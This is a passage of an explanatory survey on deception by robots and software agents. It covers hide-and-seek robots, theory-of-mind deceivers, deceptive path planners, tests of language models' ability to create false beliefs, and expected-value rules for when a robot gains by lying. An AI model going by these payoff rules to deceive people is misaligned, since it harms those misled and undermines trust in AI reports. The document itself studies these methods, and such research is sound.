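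Next, the program multiplies the mark's outcomes by these beliefs. Searching right when the hider is on the right is worth 0.931 × 10, or about 9.3, and searching left when the hider is on the right is worth about −9.3. The program then adds up the entries for each search to get the mark's expected outcome, which is 8.6 for the right corridor and −9.3 for each of the others. It therefore predicts that the mark will search on the right. The averages in the improved measure of closeness are these totals divided by three, so they reflect the mark's likely choice much better than the separate entries do.

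Wagner and Arkin define the network's central variable in two ways, as the hider's location and as the corridor that the mark will search. These are the same only if the mark believes the signals and searches where they point. The network also has no variable for whether somebody planted the signals.

### Hide-and-seek in simulation

In the simulated experiment, a hider picks one of three corridors at random and a seeker may search only one. Seekers can have any combination of infrared sensing, hearing and vision, which makes eight types, including one with no sensors. The hider can plant a heat signature, a sound or tracks, and each works only on a seeker with the matching sensor.

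Before hiding, the hider asks the seeker up to three questions, such as whether it has an infrared sensor, and the seeker always answers truthfully. These questions are a substitute for perception. Wagner and Arkin suggest that a more realistic robot might look at the seeker and notice a camera or a microphone, but they consider building that ability far beyond the scope of their work.

The hider escaped in 78 per cent of runs when it asked nothing and in 95 per cent when it asked all three questions. Both figures include lucky escapes, because a seeker that guesses at random misses two times in three. The seekers without sensors missed the hider about 66 per cent of the time. If a signal misleads a share *s* of seekers and the rest guess, the hider's escape rate is *s* + ⅔(1 − *s*). Solving for *s* gives the share of seekers misled as about 34 per cent with no questions and 85 per cent with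 three.

The hider succeeded 95 per cent of the time, close to the maximum possible of about 96 per cent. Even a perfect hider would sometimes be found, because one seeker type in eight senses nothing and finds the hider a third of the time. The hider could get so close to the maximum because the seekers believed whatever they sensed.

The hider seems to have sent one signal per run, which is why its questions mattered. With no information, it would pick a signal that half the seekers could detect and escape about 83 per cent of the time, which is at the edge of the margin around the reported 78. One answer would raise the rate to about 92 per cent, and two to 96. A third would add nothing, because after two answers of "no" the hider would try the remaining signal anyway. A hider that could put heat, sound and tracks together in the same wrong corridor, as in the Bayesian example, would reach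 96 per cent without asking anything. Knowing the mark's sensors is therefore much more useful when the robot has to choose between signals than when it can send all of them.

Wagner and Arkin describe thirty runs for each number of questions, but their reported results suggest there were more. They give confidence intervals of ±5 points for the 78 per cent and ±3 for the 95 per cent, whereas thirty runs would give about ±15 and ±8. Thirty runs also can't produce either percentage. For example, 23 escapes in 30 is 77 per cent and 24 is 80. Thirty runs for each of the eight seeker types, or 240 for each number of questions, would fit both the percentages and the intervals. If this inference is right, the difference between 78 and 95 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance.

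Wagner and Arkin chose not to test against a control algorithm because any improvement might only show that the control was weak. They also recognised that a deceiver may succeed because its target is weak, and they varied the seekers so that no single tactic would always win. But the seekers differed only in what they could sense, and none of them ever doubted a signal.

### Hide-and-seek with real robots

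The physical version used the Rovio, a small wheeled robot with a webcam, as both hider and seeker. Blue, red and green markers stood along the routes to three hiding places, and a robot typically knocked some over on its way. The hider drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers fell, and the seeker did the same separately. The table gives the share of drives on which each marker fell.

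| Destination | Hider's drives: blue, red, green | Seeker's drives: blue, red, green |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.0 |
| Centre | 0.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.2 |

These numbers replace the probabilities for heat, sound and tracks. If only the red marker is down, the centre is the most likely destination. The hider therefore sends its false message by driving as if it were going to the centre and knocking over the red marker. It then turns towards the left or the right, ideally without touching anything else.

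The hider predicts the seeker's belief from its own drives, which assumes that the seeker's experience has been similar. In the worked example with only the red marker down, Wagner and Arkin report beliefs of 0.06 for left, 0.94 for centre and 0 for right. They present these values as the hider's calculation, but the values follow from the seeker's column. The hider's own column gives about 0.09, 0.85 and 0.06. Both columns make the centre the most likely location, so the error is harmless here, but the difference shows that a deceiver's estimate of a belief can differ from the actual belief even when the two robots are the same model.

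The deception succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. All five failures happened because the hider failed to knock over the markers it intended to. In two of them it tried to hit the red marker and missed everything, and in the other three it accidentally hit a marker that revealed its real position. It produced the wrong pattern in seven trials but escaped by luck in two of them.

Escaping in 15 trials out of 20 doesn't show that the false trail beat chance, because a hider would escape a seeker that searches at random at least that often in about 30 per cent of such experiments. But the seeker in this experiment read the markers. If the markers fall independently at the rates in the table, it would find a hider that drove straight to its hiding place about 87 per cent of the time, so 15 escapes out of 20 is a very large improvement over driving straight there.

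The correct baseline therefore depends on whether the hider could have avoided leaving a trail. If it couldn't, the comparison should be with driving straight. If it could pass without touching any marker, the baseline is the two-in-three rate of random search. The seeker takes untouched markers as a sign of the right-hand place, so it would always look there and would miss a randomly placed hider two times in three. The experiment supports the claim that a false trail is better than a true one, but not that it is better than no trail.

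The trials in which the hider produced the intended pattern are a better test of the prediction. There were 13, and the seeker went to the wrong place in all of them. Random search would miss 13 times in a row only about once in 200 attempts. The hider predicted the seeker's response correctly whenever it produced the pattern, but it had difficulty driving accurately enough to do so.

### A mark that suspects

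Each run was a single encounter, and neither robot revised its model of the other afterwards. Wagner and Arkin chose this design to keep the experiment from becoming a contest between learning algorithms, and it also meant that no seeker could learn from having been fooled. The Rovio seeker had learned only from its own drives, none of them deceptive, so nothing in its experience connected a fallen red marker with a hider on the left.

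It is odd to assume that an agent would answer truthfully about its sensors to an opponent. A seeker that has only a camera could claim to have only an infrared sensor. The hider would then plant a heat signature that the seeker can't detect, so the false signal wouldn't affect the seeker's guess.

Suspicion would change the results much more. Suppose, using the probabilities inferred above, that the mark finds heat, sound and tracks all on the right. Before looking, it assigned probability *q* to the hider planting all three together in one of the two corridors where the hider isn't. The right corridor now scores 0.216(1 − *q*), because planted signals would never point to the hider's actual corridor. Each of the others scores 0.008(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*. The scores are equal when *q* is about 0.29.

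A mark that thinks a trick is any more likely than this will avoid the corridor with the signals. The false trail then raises the mark's chance of finding the hider from one in three to one in two, because it rules out a corridor where the hider isn't. The hider's program would not predict this, because its network models a mark for whom *q* is zero.

A deceiver could allow for the mark's suspicion, but a clever mark could allow for that in turn. Wagner and Arkin mention this regress, in which the deceiver knows that the mud trail is fake, the mark knows that the deceiver knows, the deceiver knows that the mark knows this, and so on. Their program stops at the first step, estimating what the mark will believe about the hider's location but not what the mark believes about the hider's intentions. They say they did not explore having the mark model its partner.

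### Agents that simulate another mind

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. A first-order belief is about what someone thinks about the world, such as "the soldier thinks I went right". A second-order belief is about what someone thinks someone else believes, such as "the soldier thinks I expect him to follow the tracks".

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues describe a software agent that relies on this ability to deceive in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019). They define deception as intentionally making another agent believe something the deceiver thinks is false, to achieve a further goal. Unlike Bond and Robinson's definition, this one excludes the grasshopper. It also covers true statements that lead the target to a false conclusion.

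In one model, the deceiver has a stored list of the mark's beliefs, including the rules by which the mark draws conclusions. When the mark asks a question, the deceiver adds each possible answer in turn to its copy of those beliefs and checks whether the conclusion it wants would follow. For example, a car dealer wants to sell a BMW that he thinks is unsafe, and he knows that the buyer will buy any car they believe is safe. The dealer simulates both answers and finds that only "it's safe" leads to a sale.

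The deceiver then estimates its chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the mark's trust in it, its skill at reading that trust, and its confidence in its model of the mark. The dealer has 0.8 for each, so the estimate is 0.51. A reckless deceiver requires an estimate of at least 0.25 and a cautious one requires 0.75, so the dealer would lie if reckless and tell the truth if cautious. A cautious deceiver hardly ever lies, because even three values of 0.9 give only 0.73.

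Unlike the hide-and-seek robot, this deceiver can decide that a promising signal is too unlikely to work. The formula is crude because the multiplication always makes a deceiver that reads trust poorly more pessimistic, when it should make it less sure of its estimate. Sarkadi and colleagues do not explain how to calculate the three numbers and refer readers to other work.

A cautious deceiver can unintentionally mislead a sceptical mark by answering honestly. Sceptical marks believe an answer only if their trust is at least 0.75, and otherwise believe the opposite. Suppose the mark's trust is 0.4 and the deceiver's skill and confidence are both 0.8. The estimate is 0.26, so a cautious deceiver gives the honest answer. The sceptical mark assumes this is a lie, believes the opposite, and reaches the conclusion the deceiver had wanted but decided not to pursue.

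Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception and conclude that scepticism can harm the sceptic. Their definition of deception requires intent, so strictly the sceptic has misled itself. The result also depends on the question having only two possible answers. If there are two corridors and a seeker distrusts the tracks in one, it has only the other to search, but with three corridors it still has to choose between the remaining two.

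A deceiver could exploit such a mark by deliberately telling the truth, but this one can't plan to because, like the hide-and-seek program, it assumes in its simulation that the mark will believe what it hears. Distrust only lowers the estimated chance of success. Sarkadi and colleagues note that their agents would need a higher order of theory of mind to use the truth deliberately. They implemented the model in Jason, a programming language for software agents, and worked through the combinations of cautious or reckless deceivers with credulous or sceptical marks. This shows what follows from the rules, but they did not test whether people respond to answers in this way. A paper in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) compares three models of deception in dialogue games. These models also combine theory of mind with agents that have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

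### How many levels are enough

Reasoning about what each agent thinks the other believes has no logical end, but a deceiver may not have to take it far. Dias, Aylett and Paiva (2013) gave characters in a children's training game either one or two levels of theory of mind, and their results were consistent with the hypothesis that two levels support deception better. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) limits its deceivers to second-order reasoning, citing earlier findings that deeper levels add little benefit. To show why the second level is needed, it gives the example of a player on the red side who can see a general. Acting on this knowledge gives the player away if the opponent knows what red can see, but may be safe if the opponent doesn't.

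People seem to reason to about the same depth. In *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, Top, de Weerd and colleagues studied a variant of rock-paper-scissors with 24 actions arranged in a circle. One player first announces a move and may then play a different one. Participants mostly lied and usually used no more than second-order theory of mind. The evolutionary game theory study *Theory of mind* argues that limited depth can be the best strategy even if deeper reasoning has no biological cost.

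The right signal depends on how deeply the mark reasons, however, so the deceiver can't just reason as deeply as possible. Against a suspicious soldier, the robot might do best to leave tracks to its real hiding place, but a trusting soldier would follow them and find it. The hider in the simulation could ask about sensors, but it couldn't have used any of its questions to tell these two soldiers apart.

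Marks can also adapt. In the simulated societies of *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), agents that investigate deception need to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them, which produces a cycle of escalation. A robot with a fixed model of its marks would fall behind in such a cycle.

### What current language models can infer

Wagner and Arkin had to build the mark's beliefs into a network by hand. Large language models might instead infer those beliefs from a description of the scene. The standard test of this ability is the false-belief task from child psychology, in which one person puts an object somewhere, another moves it while the first is away, and the child has to work out where the first person thinks it is.

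Earlier models did well on the standard stories but sometimes failed when a detail changed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 test by Ullman that used a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly attributed a false belief to a person who saw only the label, but it did the same when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn. A robot with this weakness might expect a soldier to follow a false trail even if he had watched the robot lay it. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) adds that accuracy fell on second-order tasks and reports calls for tests that can't have appeared in the models' training data.

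These tests measure whether a model can tell what somebody believes, but not whether it can create a belief, as a deceiver must. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues measured both abilities in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026). They asked six models to create specified beliefs in fictional characters by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, to make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception, a model can bring her and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. The order matters, as it does with muddy tracks, because Olivia must leave before the laptop is moved.

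The researchers also gave the models a story in which the same beliefs had already formed and asked questions about it. Forty people attempted the planning tasks using a click-and-drag display. The percentages below, calculated from the published results, are for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| | Created the required beliefs | Answered every question about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
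| Human participants | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |

The two remaining models, both older and smaller versions of Claude, almost never succeeded at planning. The Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and Gemini models in the table were much better at understanding a false belief than at producing one. GPT-5 showed no significant difference between the two. A high score on a question-and-answer test is therefore weak evidence that a system could plan a deception. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

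The models' success rates also varied more than people's across the five settings, which included a hotel, a wedding reception and a military base. Slater and colleagues found that both models and people did better at creating true beliefs than false ones. They regard this gap as an encouraging sign for safety, though it was much smaller for GPT-5.

The fictional characters were even easier to deceive than the simulated seekers. They went wherever the model sent them, believed only what they had seen, and never questioned why someone had asked them to leave the room. The models also moved objects just by naming the action, so they could not fail as the Rovio did when it missed the red marker.

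## Planners that mislead an observer through movement

The Rovio hider chose its false signal first, then drove to produce it. Other researchers build the deception into the path planner, the software that works out a robot's route. The planner scores each possible path by how efficient it is and what an observer would infer from it, then takes the best-scoring one. It has no separate yes-or-no test for whether to deceive. Depending on the scores, the robot may mislead the observer for most of the way, for a few steps or not at all.

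These researchers call the mark the observer, and they use "deception" more broadly than Bond and Robinson do. They include paths that suggest a false destination, but also paths that only keep the real one unclear.

### How an observer infers a goal

The usual observer model assumes that a robot takes an efficient route to its goal. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, use the following version. A robot has moved from its start *S* to its current position *Q* and could be heading for any of several goals. The observer gives each goal *G* this probability:

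P(*G* | path so far) = (1/*Z*) × exp(−*C* − *V*(*Q*, *G*)) / exp(−*V*(*S*, *G*)) × P(*G*)

*C* is the cost of the path so far, *V*(*Q*, *G*) is the lowest possible cost of getting from *Q* to *G*, and P(*G*) is the goal's probability before the robot moved. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction compares the best journey to *G* that includes the path so far with the best journey to *G* from the start, so a goal becomes less likely if the path so far is a wasteful way to reach it.

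*C* is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. With equal starting probabilities, each goal's probability is then proportional to exp(*V*(*S*, *G*) − *V*(*Q*, *G*)), which depends only on how much closer the robot has come to that goal, not on the route it took.

The most deceptive path, in this model, minimises the probability of the true goal added up over the whole journey.

### A grid with two goals

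Suppose a robot moves one square at a time on a grid, and the length of a path is its number of steps. The robot's true goal is four rows up and two columns to the right of its start, and a decoy goal is four rows up and two columns to the left. Both are six steps away, and the observer initially considers them equally likely.

A step up brings the robot closer to both goals and leaves the observer's belief unchanged. A step to the right brings it closer to the true goal and further from the decoy. If the robot is *x* columns to the right of its start, the observer assigns the true goal a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2*x*)), where *x* is negative to the left of the start. The formula holds anywhere between the columns of the two goals.

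The table gives the observer's belief in the true goal after each step on four paths. None of them passes through the decoy.

| Step | Right 2, up 4 | Up 4, right 2 | Left 1, up 4, right 3 | Left 2, up 3, right 1, up 1, right 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
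| 5 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 7 | | | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 8 | | | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 9 | | | | 0.88 |
| 10 | | | | 0.98 |
| **Extra steps** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **Sum of beliefs** | 6.29 | 4.36 | 3.46 | 3.29 |

The first two paths are equally short, but going up first hides the goal for four steps. A detour of one column makes the observer favour the decoy for five steps and adds two steps to the path. The wider detour makes the observer almost certain that the decoy is the goal, but lowers the sum by only another 0.17.

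The size of the robot's detour depends on the penalty for each step. If the planner adds this penalty to the sum of beliefs, the robot takes the widest detour when the penalty is below about 0.08 and a one-column detour when it is between 0.08 and 0.45. Above 0.45, the robot goes up first and makes no detour. A limit on the number of steps has a similar effect. With a limit of six, the robot can only go up first, and with a limit of eight, it can take the one-column detour.

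### Whether people are fooled, and fooled again

Dragan and colleagues first asked six novices and a professional animator to draw misleading paths for a dot on a screen, to study how people would make a robot deceive. The novices exaggerated the dot's movement towards the wrong goal in 67 per cent of cases, switched back and forth between the goals in 14 per cent, and kept the goal ambiguous in 5 per cent. The planner can produce all three strategies by changing what it optimises. It starts with the straight path and repeatedly bends it to improve the score, so it may settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall.

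They then showed other people videos of a moving dot, stopped partway, and asked which goal it was heading for. Each of the 234 participants saw only one clip. The planner's exaggerated path misled far more people than a straight path did, and almost as many as the animator's. Viewers recognised the real goal earlier on the planner's path than on one drawn by a novice, in which the dot hovered around the wrong goal. Of those who saw the last clip of the planner's path, 65 per cent named the right goal.

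In a comparison of the three strategies with 313 participants, exaggeration misled people most, followed by ambiguity and then switching. The observer model predicts that exaggeration will work best because it pushes the true goal's probability below one half, while ambiguity only keeps it near one half. But many people who saw the ambiguous path were confident that the dot was heading for one of the goals, when it was moving straight up the middle. The method also worked on a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles, in a study with 120 participants.

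The last study tested whether people could be fooled repeatedly. Fifty-one participants each watched six rounds, guessed the goal at the midpoint and then saw where the dot went. One group saw only exaggerated paths and another saw only ambiguous ones. For the third group, the robot exaggerated in the first round and then mixed exaggerated paths with honest ones that clearly showed the true goal. This mixture came from a simple game in which the robot lies or tells the truth, the person trusts or distrusts it, and the robot's best strategy is to lie at random half the time.

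In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone who saw it, while ambiguity fooled about 40 per cent. By the sixth round, people who had seen only exaggeration were catching on, and ambiguity fooled significantly more people. Over all six rounds, the mixture did best.

The mixture's lead may be partly due to the sequence of paths. The robot exaggerated in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and was honest in rounds 3 and 5, so a person who always believed it would have been wrong four times out of six. That person would have made fewer mistakes if more rounds had been honest. The decline of pure exaggeration is easier to interpret, because when there are only two goals, a robot that always points to the wrong one eventually reveals the right one.

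In a game against the robot arm, seven of the 12 players recognised that it had misled them intentionally, and players' trust in it fell. Three of the others thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons.

### How close to the goal the deception can last

A robot that stops at its goal must eventually reveal it. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina work out how late the robot can do this. They call a step truthful if the observer considers the true goal more likely than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. The last deceptive point is the last place on a path where the observer is misled or undecided.

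For each goal, their observer takes the cost of reaching it from the robot's current position and subtracts the cost of reaching it from the start. The observer considers the goal with the lowest result the most likely. As in the grid example, only the start and the current position matter, so a program can calculate the observer's beliefs for a whole map in advance.

The tipping point between the true goal and a decoy lies on a shortest path between them. Let *r* be the distance from the true goal to that point, *a* the distance from the start to the true goal, *b* the distance from the start to the decoy, and *c* the distance between the goals. At the tipping point the two cost differences are equal:

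*r* − *a* = (*c* − *r*) − *b*, so *r* = (*c* + *a* − *b*) / 2

With several decoys, the smallest value of *r* applies. Once the robot is closer to its goal than that distance, every step is truthful and further detours are useless. In the grid, *a* and *b* are 6 and *c* is 4, so *r* is 2. This matches the table, where the belief on every path except the one that goes right first is still 0.50 when the robot is two steps from its goal, and 0.88 one step later.

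Masters and Sardina tested four strategies on 50 problems from video-game maps, adding three candidate goals to each problem. They checked each path at several points before it came within the radius *r*. The table includes ordinary shortest paths for comparison.

| Strategy | Average path cost | Paths deceptive halfway to the radius | Paths deceptive just before the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the true goal | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
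| Go to the decoy, then the true goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Go to the tipping point, then the true goal | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, but favour the decoy on the way | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| The same, but exclude every truthful step | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Visiting the decoy made the path 74 per cent longer than the shortest one, while excluding truthful steps made it only 15 per cent longer. Excluding truthful steps took far longer to compute, but preparing a map of beliefs in advance would remove most of that delay.

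Masters and Sardina measured deception with an observer model rather than human participants. The last strategy used the same kind of model to exclude truthful steps, so its perfect score confirms that the planner works as designed, but not that it would mislead a person. They point out that the decoy strategy would fail against a person, because a robot that reaches the decoy and keeps going has shown that the decoy is not its goal. Their observer model misses this because it ignores the route.

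### Time limits and uncertain journeys

*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) extends the approach to journeys whose outcome is partly random, such as a drive through traffic. It models the journey as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. The planner calculates how many times, on average, the robot should take each action in each state. The expected deception score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so linear programming, a standard method, can find the best plan overall. A second calculation finds the fastest plan among those that are equally deceptive.

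The observer model of Savas and colleagues adds a setting for how efficiently the observer expects the robot to move. An observer who expects a lot of wandering learns little from a detour. In the grid, if the observer gave each step a tenth as much weight, even moving two columns to the left would lower the belief in the true goal only from 0.50 to 0.40. With such an observer, their planner takes a shortest path.

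In a study with 320 people on a nine-by-nine grid with obstacles, their planner caused wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as Dragan and colleagues' method. Masters and Sardina's simplest strategy, going to the decoy first, also did significantly better than Dragan and colleagues' method. The obstacles mattered because a method that gradually bends a straight path can miss a better route on the other side of a wall.

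A second study, with 240 people and four possible goals, gave less clear results. Savas and colleagues' planner did better than the decoy strategy, but on this map the decoy strategy produced the same route as the shortest path. Their planner was not significantly better than Dragan and colleagues' at causing a wrong first guess. It did better only when participants could also name a second choice.

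Savas and colleagues also planned a drive across Manhattan using recorded traffic speeds. The vehicle had to arrive on time with a probability of at least 0.8. It took a shortest route when allowed 30 minutes, but first crossed the island towards a decoy destination when allowed 40. The time limit therefore determined whether the vehicle deceived, even though the planner had no rule about when to deceive.

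Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, can also produce such plans. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) uses learned estimates of how good each action is for reaching each goal. The further the robot's actions are from the best ones for a goal, the less the observer believes the robot is pursuing that goal, and the robot tries to keep the observer uncertain. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler, in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, object that earlier planners do not carry over to new problems because they need a complete view of the environment and a perfect model of it. They train a deceptive policy, a learned rule for choosing actions, on maps represented as networks of connected points.

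### Observers who act, expect a trick or learn

The methods above assume a naive observer who watches but does not interfere. Work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes different parts of that assumption.

*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) lets the observer block or slow down parts of the route. The observer picks the intervention it expects to delay the robot most, given its beliefs about the robot's goal. The robot therefore chooses movements that give the observer little useful information for that choice. A false belief helps the robot only if it changes the intervention. In grid experiments, this method produced faster journeys than planners designed for passive observers, as long as the observer intervened during the part of the journey when deception mattered. The observer still doesn't expect to be misled.

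In *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025), Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues drop that assumption. An attacker travels to one of two goals, and after each move a defender places resources at one of them, knowing that the movement may be a trick. The researchers look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own. In the one they find, the defender works out what share of the last move was new progress towards the goal that seemed more likely at the start. It places resources at that goal with a probability equal to that share, and otherwise at the other goal.

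The grid above shows why this defence works. Suppose the defender posts one guard per step and watches for progress towards the right-hand goal. An attacker who wants that goal will face six guards on any route that stays away from the other goal. An attacker who wants the left-hand goal can go up four steps, while the defender posts every guard on the right, and then turn left and face only two. If it first exaggerates by one column to the right, it faces three. If it exaggerates by two columns, following the mirror image of the longest path in the table, it faces five. The attacker's best deception here is therefore to go straight up, without a detour.

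Rostobaya and colleagues found a similar pattern on 20-by-20 grids, with 200 random maps for each obstacle density. Against the equilibrium defender, ambiguous paths worked better than exaggerated ones, the reverse of what Dragan and colleagues found with people who saw a single clip. Equilibrium paths worked better than both. The best amount of deception depends on the map, and from some starting positions the equilibrium attacker takes the direct path.

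The defender in this game expects deception from the start but does not learn from previous games. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study an observer that does learn. It is a neural network that receives the first 40 to 60 per cent of a path and predicts which of five goals the robot is heading for. After each journey, it updates using the whole path and the true goal. They repeated each 400-journey test 100 times.

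Earlier methods lost their effect as the observer learned their patterns. A robot that adjusted after every journey also fell behind, because each adjustment responded to an observer that had since improved. Every two journeys, Cao and colleagues' method makes a further update that accounts for how the observer is likely to change. Throughout the test, it kept the observer's belief in the true goal lower than the other methods did, but its paths were slightly longer. In a version where pirates chased the robot, they caught it more often as the observer learned, but the increase was slower than with the other methods.

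After every journey, the robot received the probabilities that the observer had given to each goal. A real deceiver would rarely have this advantage, because a soldier trying to catch the robot would have no reason to supply that information. The experiment also had no human observers, so it doesn't extend Dragan and colleagues' six rounds with people to a longer series.

### What the designer has already decided

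Dragan and colleagues say their approach complements that of Wagner and Arkin, whose program chooses among a few labelled actions and signals. A path planner can vary how much it deceives, and it counts every extra step. It can also estimate the observer's belief throughout the journey, whereas the Rovio hider predicted a single belief from the markers left standing. Finally, it can calculate that deception is not worth the extra travel, as in the 30-minute drive across Manhattan.

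But that judgement is only about whether the deception takes too much time or effort, and it comes after someone has decided that misleading the observer is desirable. The basic planners don't account for what the observer gains or loses, so they cannot distinguish an enemy from a colleague. Suppose that a hospital robot is carrying medicine and a nurse is watching to see which door to hold open. With the deceptive objective and time to spare, the robot would head for the wrong door. Wagner and Arkin's test would rule out deception here because the nurse and the robot have the same goal.

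When there are two possible goals, reversing the sign of the objective makes the robot show its destination as clearly as possible. Dragan and colleagues produced the honest paths in their six-round study this way. A program could choose the sign by testing the situation, but in all these planners the designer chooses it. Rostobaya and colleagues' game does include the observer's payoff, but every gain for the attacker is by definition an equal loss for the defender, so the rules already contain the conflict that Wagner and Arkin's program has to detect.

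## Weighing the costs of lying and of honesty

The basic path planners account for the extra travel that deception requires, but not for what the robot loses if the observer catches on. Wagner and Arkin's situational test accounts for neither. In *Robots that Need to Mislead*, an overview of his group's research for the US Navy, Arkin calls conflict and dependence an indicator of the value of deception, but these two conditions don't show whether a particular lie is better than honesty.

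Ordinary expected-value reasoning can supply that comparison. It needs five quantities:

- *H* is the robot's outcome if it is honest.
- *S* is its outcome if it deceives and the mark believes it.
- *C* is its outcome if it deceives and the mark sees through it.
- *q* is the chance that the mark believes it.
- *L* is the later loss the robot can expect because people trust it less.

The robot should deceive only if

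*qS* + (1 − *q*)*C* − *L* > *H*

If *L* is zero, lying and honesty are equally good when *q* equals

(*H* − *C*) / (*S* − *C*)

This is the break-even chance. The numerator is how much worse a failed lie is than honesty, and the denominator is how much better a successful lie is than a failed one. The effort of deceiving, such as the time it takes to lay false tracks, is subtracted from both *S* and *C*. The rule includes only the robot's own outcomes, so it can permit a lie that greatly harms the mark.

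### Why hide-and-seek never needed the calculation

In the two-corridor game, a hider gets +10 if its false trail works and −10 if the trail fails. An honest hider, whose tracks lead to its real corridor, also gets −10. The break-even chance of success is therefore (−10 + 10) / (10 + 10) = 0, so any chance of success favours lying. Wagner and Arkin could ignore the penalty for failure in their running example because a failed lie scored no worse than honesty.

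The published procedure does not have the robot weigh the time and effort of laying a false trail against the reward of fooling its pursuer, although Evan Ackerman described it that way in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

The break-even chance of zero also assumes that the hider must leave some trail. If it can leave none, the seeker has to guess, the hider averages zero, and the break-even chance rises to 10/20, or one half. With three corridors, a hider that leaves no trail escapes two times in three and averages about 3.3. A seeker who distrusts a false trail still has two corridors to choose from, so *C* is zero on average. The break-even chance therefore falls to 3.3/10, or one third, which is how often the seeker would search the false corridor if there were no trail.

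### A lie that can backfire

Suppose a supply robot reaches a checkpoint where hostile guards take a share of every load. If it declares its load, it keeps goods worth 4 after the guards take their share. If it claims to be empty and the guards believe it, it keeps the whole load, worth 10. If they find the goods, they seize both the load and the robot, a loss of 20. Lying is better on average only if the chance of being believed is above (4 + 20) / (10 + 20) = 0.8, so a lie that works three times out of four is still a worse choice than honesty.

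Knowing more about the mark can reverse the decision. Suppose that 70 per cent of checkpoints have no scanner. Guards without a scanner believe any robot that claims to be empty, while guards with one never do. A robot that can't tell which checkpoints have scanners would average 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 by lying, so it should be honest and get 4. A robot that can tell would lie only where there is no scanner and average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The situational test would give the same answer at both kinds of checkpoint, because the payoffs, and therefore α and β, are the same.

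By the earlier estimate, the hider's questions in the hide-and-seek simulation had an effect of about this size, raising the share of seekers misled from about 34 to 85 per cent. With the checkpoint's payoffs, lying would be a serious mistake at 34 per cent but worthwhile at 85.

### When later trust decides

If the guards believe the robot nine times in ten, lying is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, which is 3 more than honesty. The robot should therefore lie if it will never use the route again.

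Now suppose that the robot will come back. The guards have an even chance of learning of the lie, either at once or later, and if they do, they take a larger share from then on. Each later honest trip is then worth 3 instead of 4, so every future trip adds 0.5 to *L*. With four more trips, *L* is 2 and lying is still better. With ten more, *L* is 5 and honesty is better. The turning point is six more trips.

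When *L* is included, the break-even chance becomes (*H* + *L* − *C*) / (*S* − *C*), which is 0.87 for four more trips and 0.97 for ten. If *L* is greater than *S* − *H*, which is 6 here, honesty is the better choice even if the guards are certain to believe the lie.

*L* can apply even to a lie that worked, because the guards may find the goods missing from their accounts a week later. *L* should exclude the seizure of the robot, which is already part of *C*. Hide-and-seek has no later rounds, so its *L* is zero. Arkin warns that the overall value of robot deception is still uncertain, particularly in repeated or extended encounters, where a robot would need a far more sophisticated model of the mark to keep a deception going.

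### Saying nothing, or only part

A robot that decides not to lie doesn't have to tell the whole truth. The supply robot could refuse to say what it is carrying. Suppose the guards then wave it through half the time, and otherwise search it and take a larger share, leaving it with 2. Silence is worth 6 on average, and the break-even chance for a lie rises from 0.8 to 0.87. A lie with a 0.85 chance of success is worth 5.5, which is better than a full declaration but worse than silence. *H* should therefore be the outcome of the best option that doesn't deceive.

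Partial disclosure is harder to classify. The robot might truthfully declare the flour on top of its load and leave out the medicine underneath. If the guards take this for a complete list, the robot has misled them with a true statement. The robot pays a share on the flour, so success is worth a little less, perhaps 8. But the guards may be less angry if they find the medicine, because the robot never denied having it. If *C* is −5, the break-even chance is 9/13, or about 0.69, which is lower than for the outright lie.

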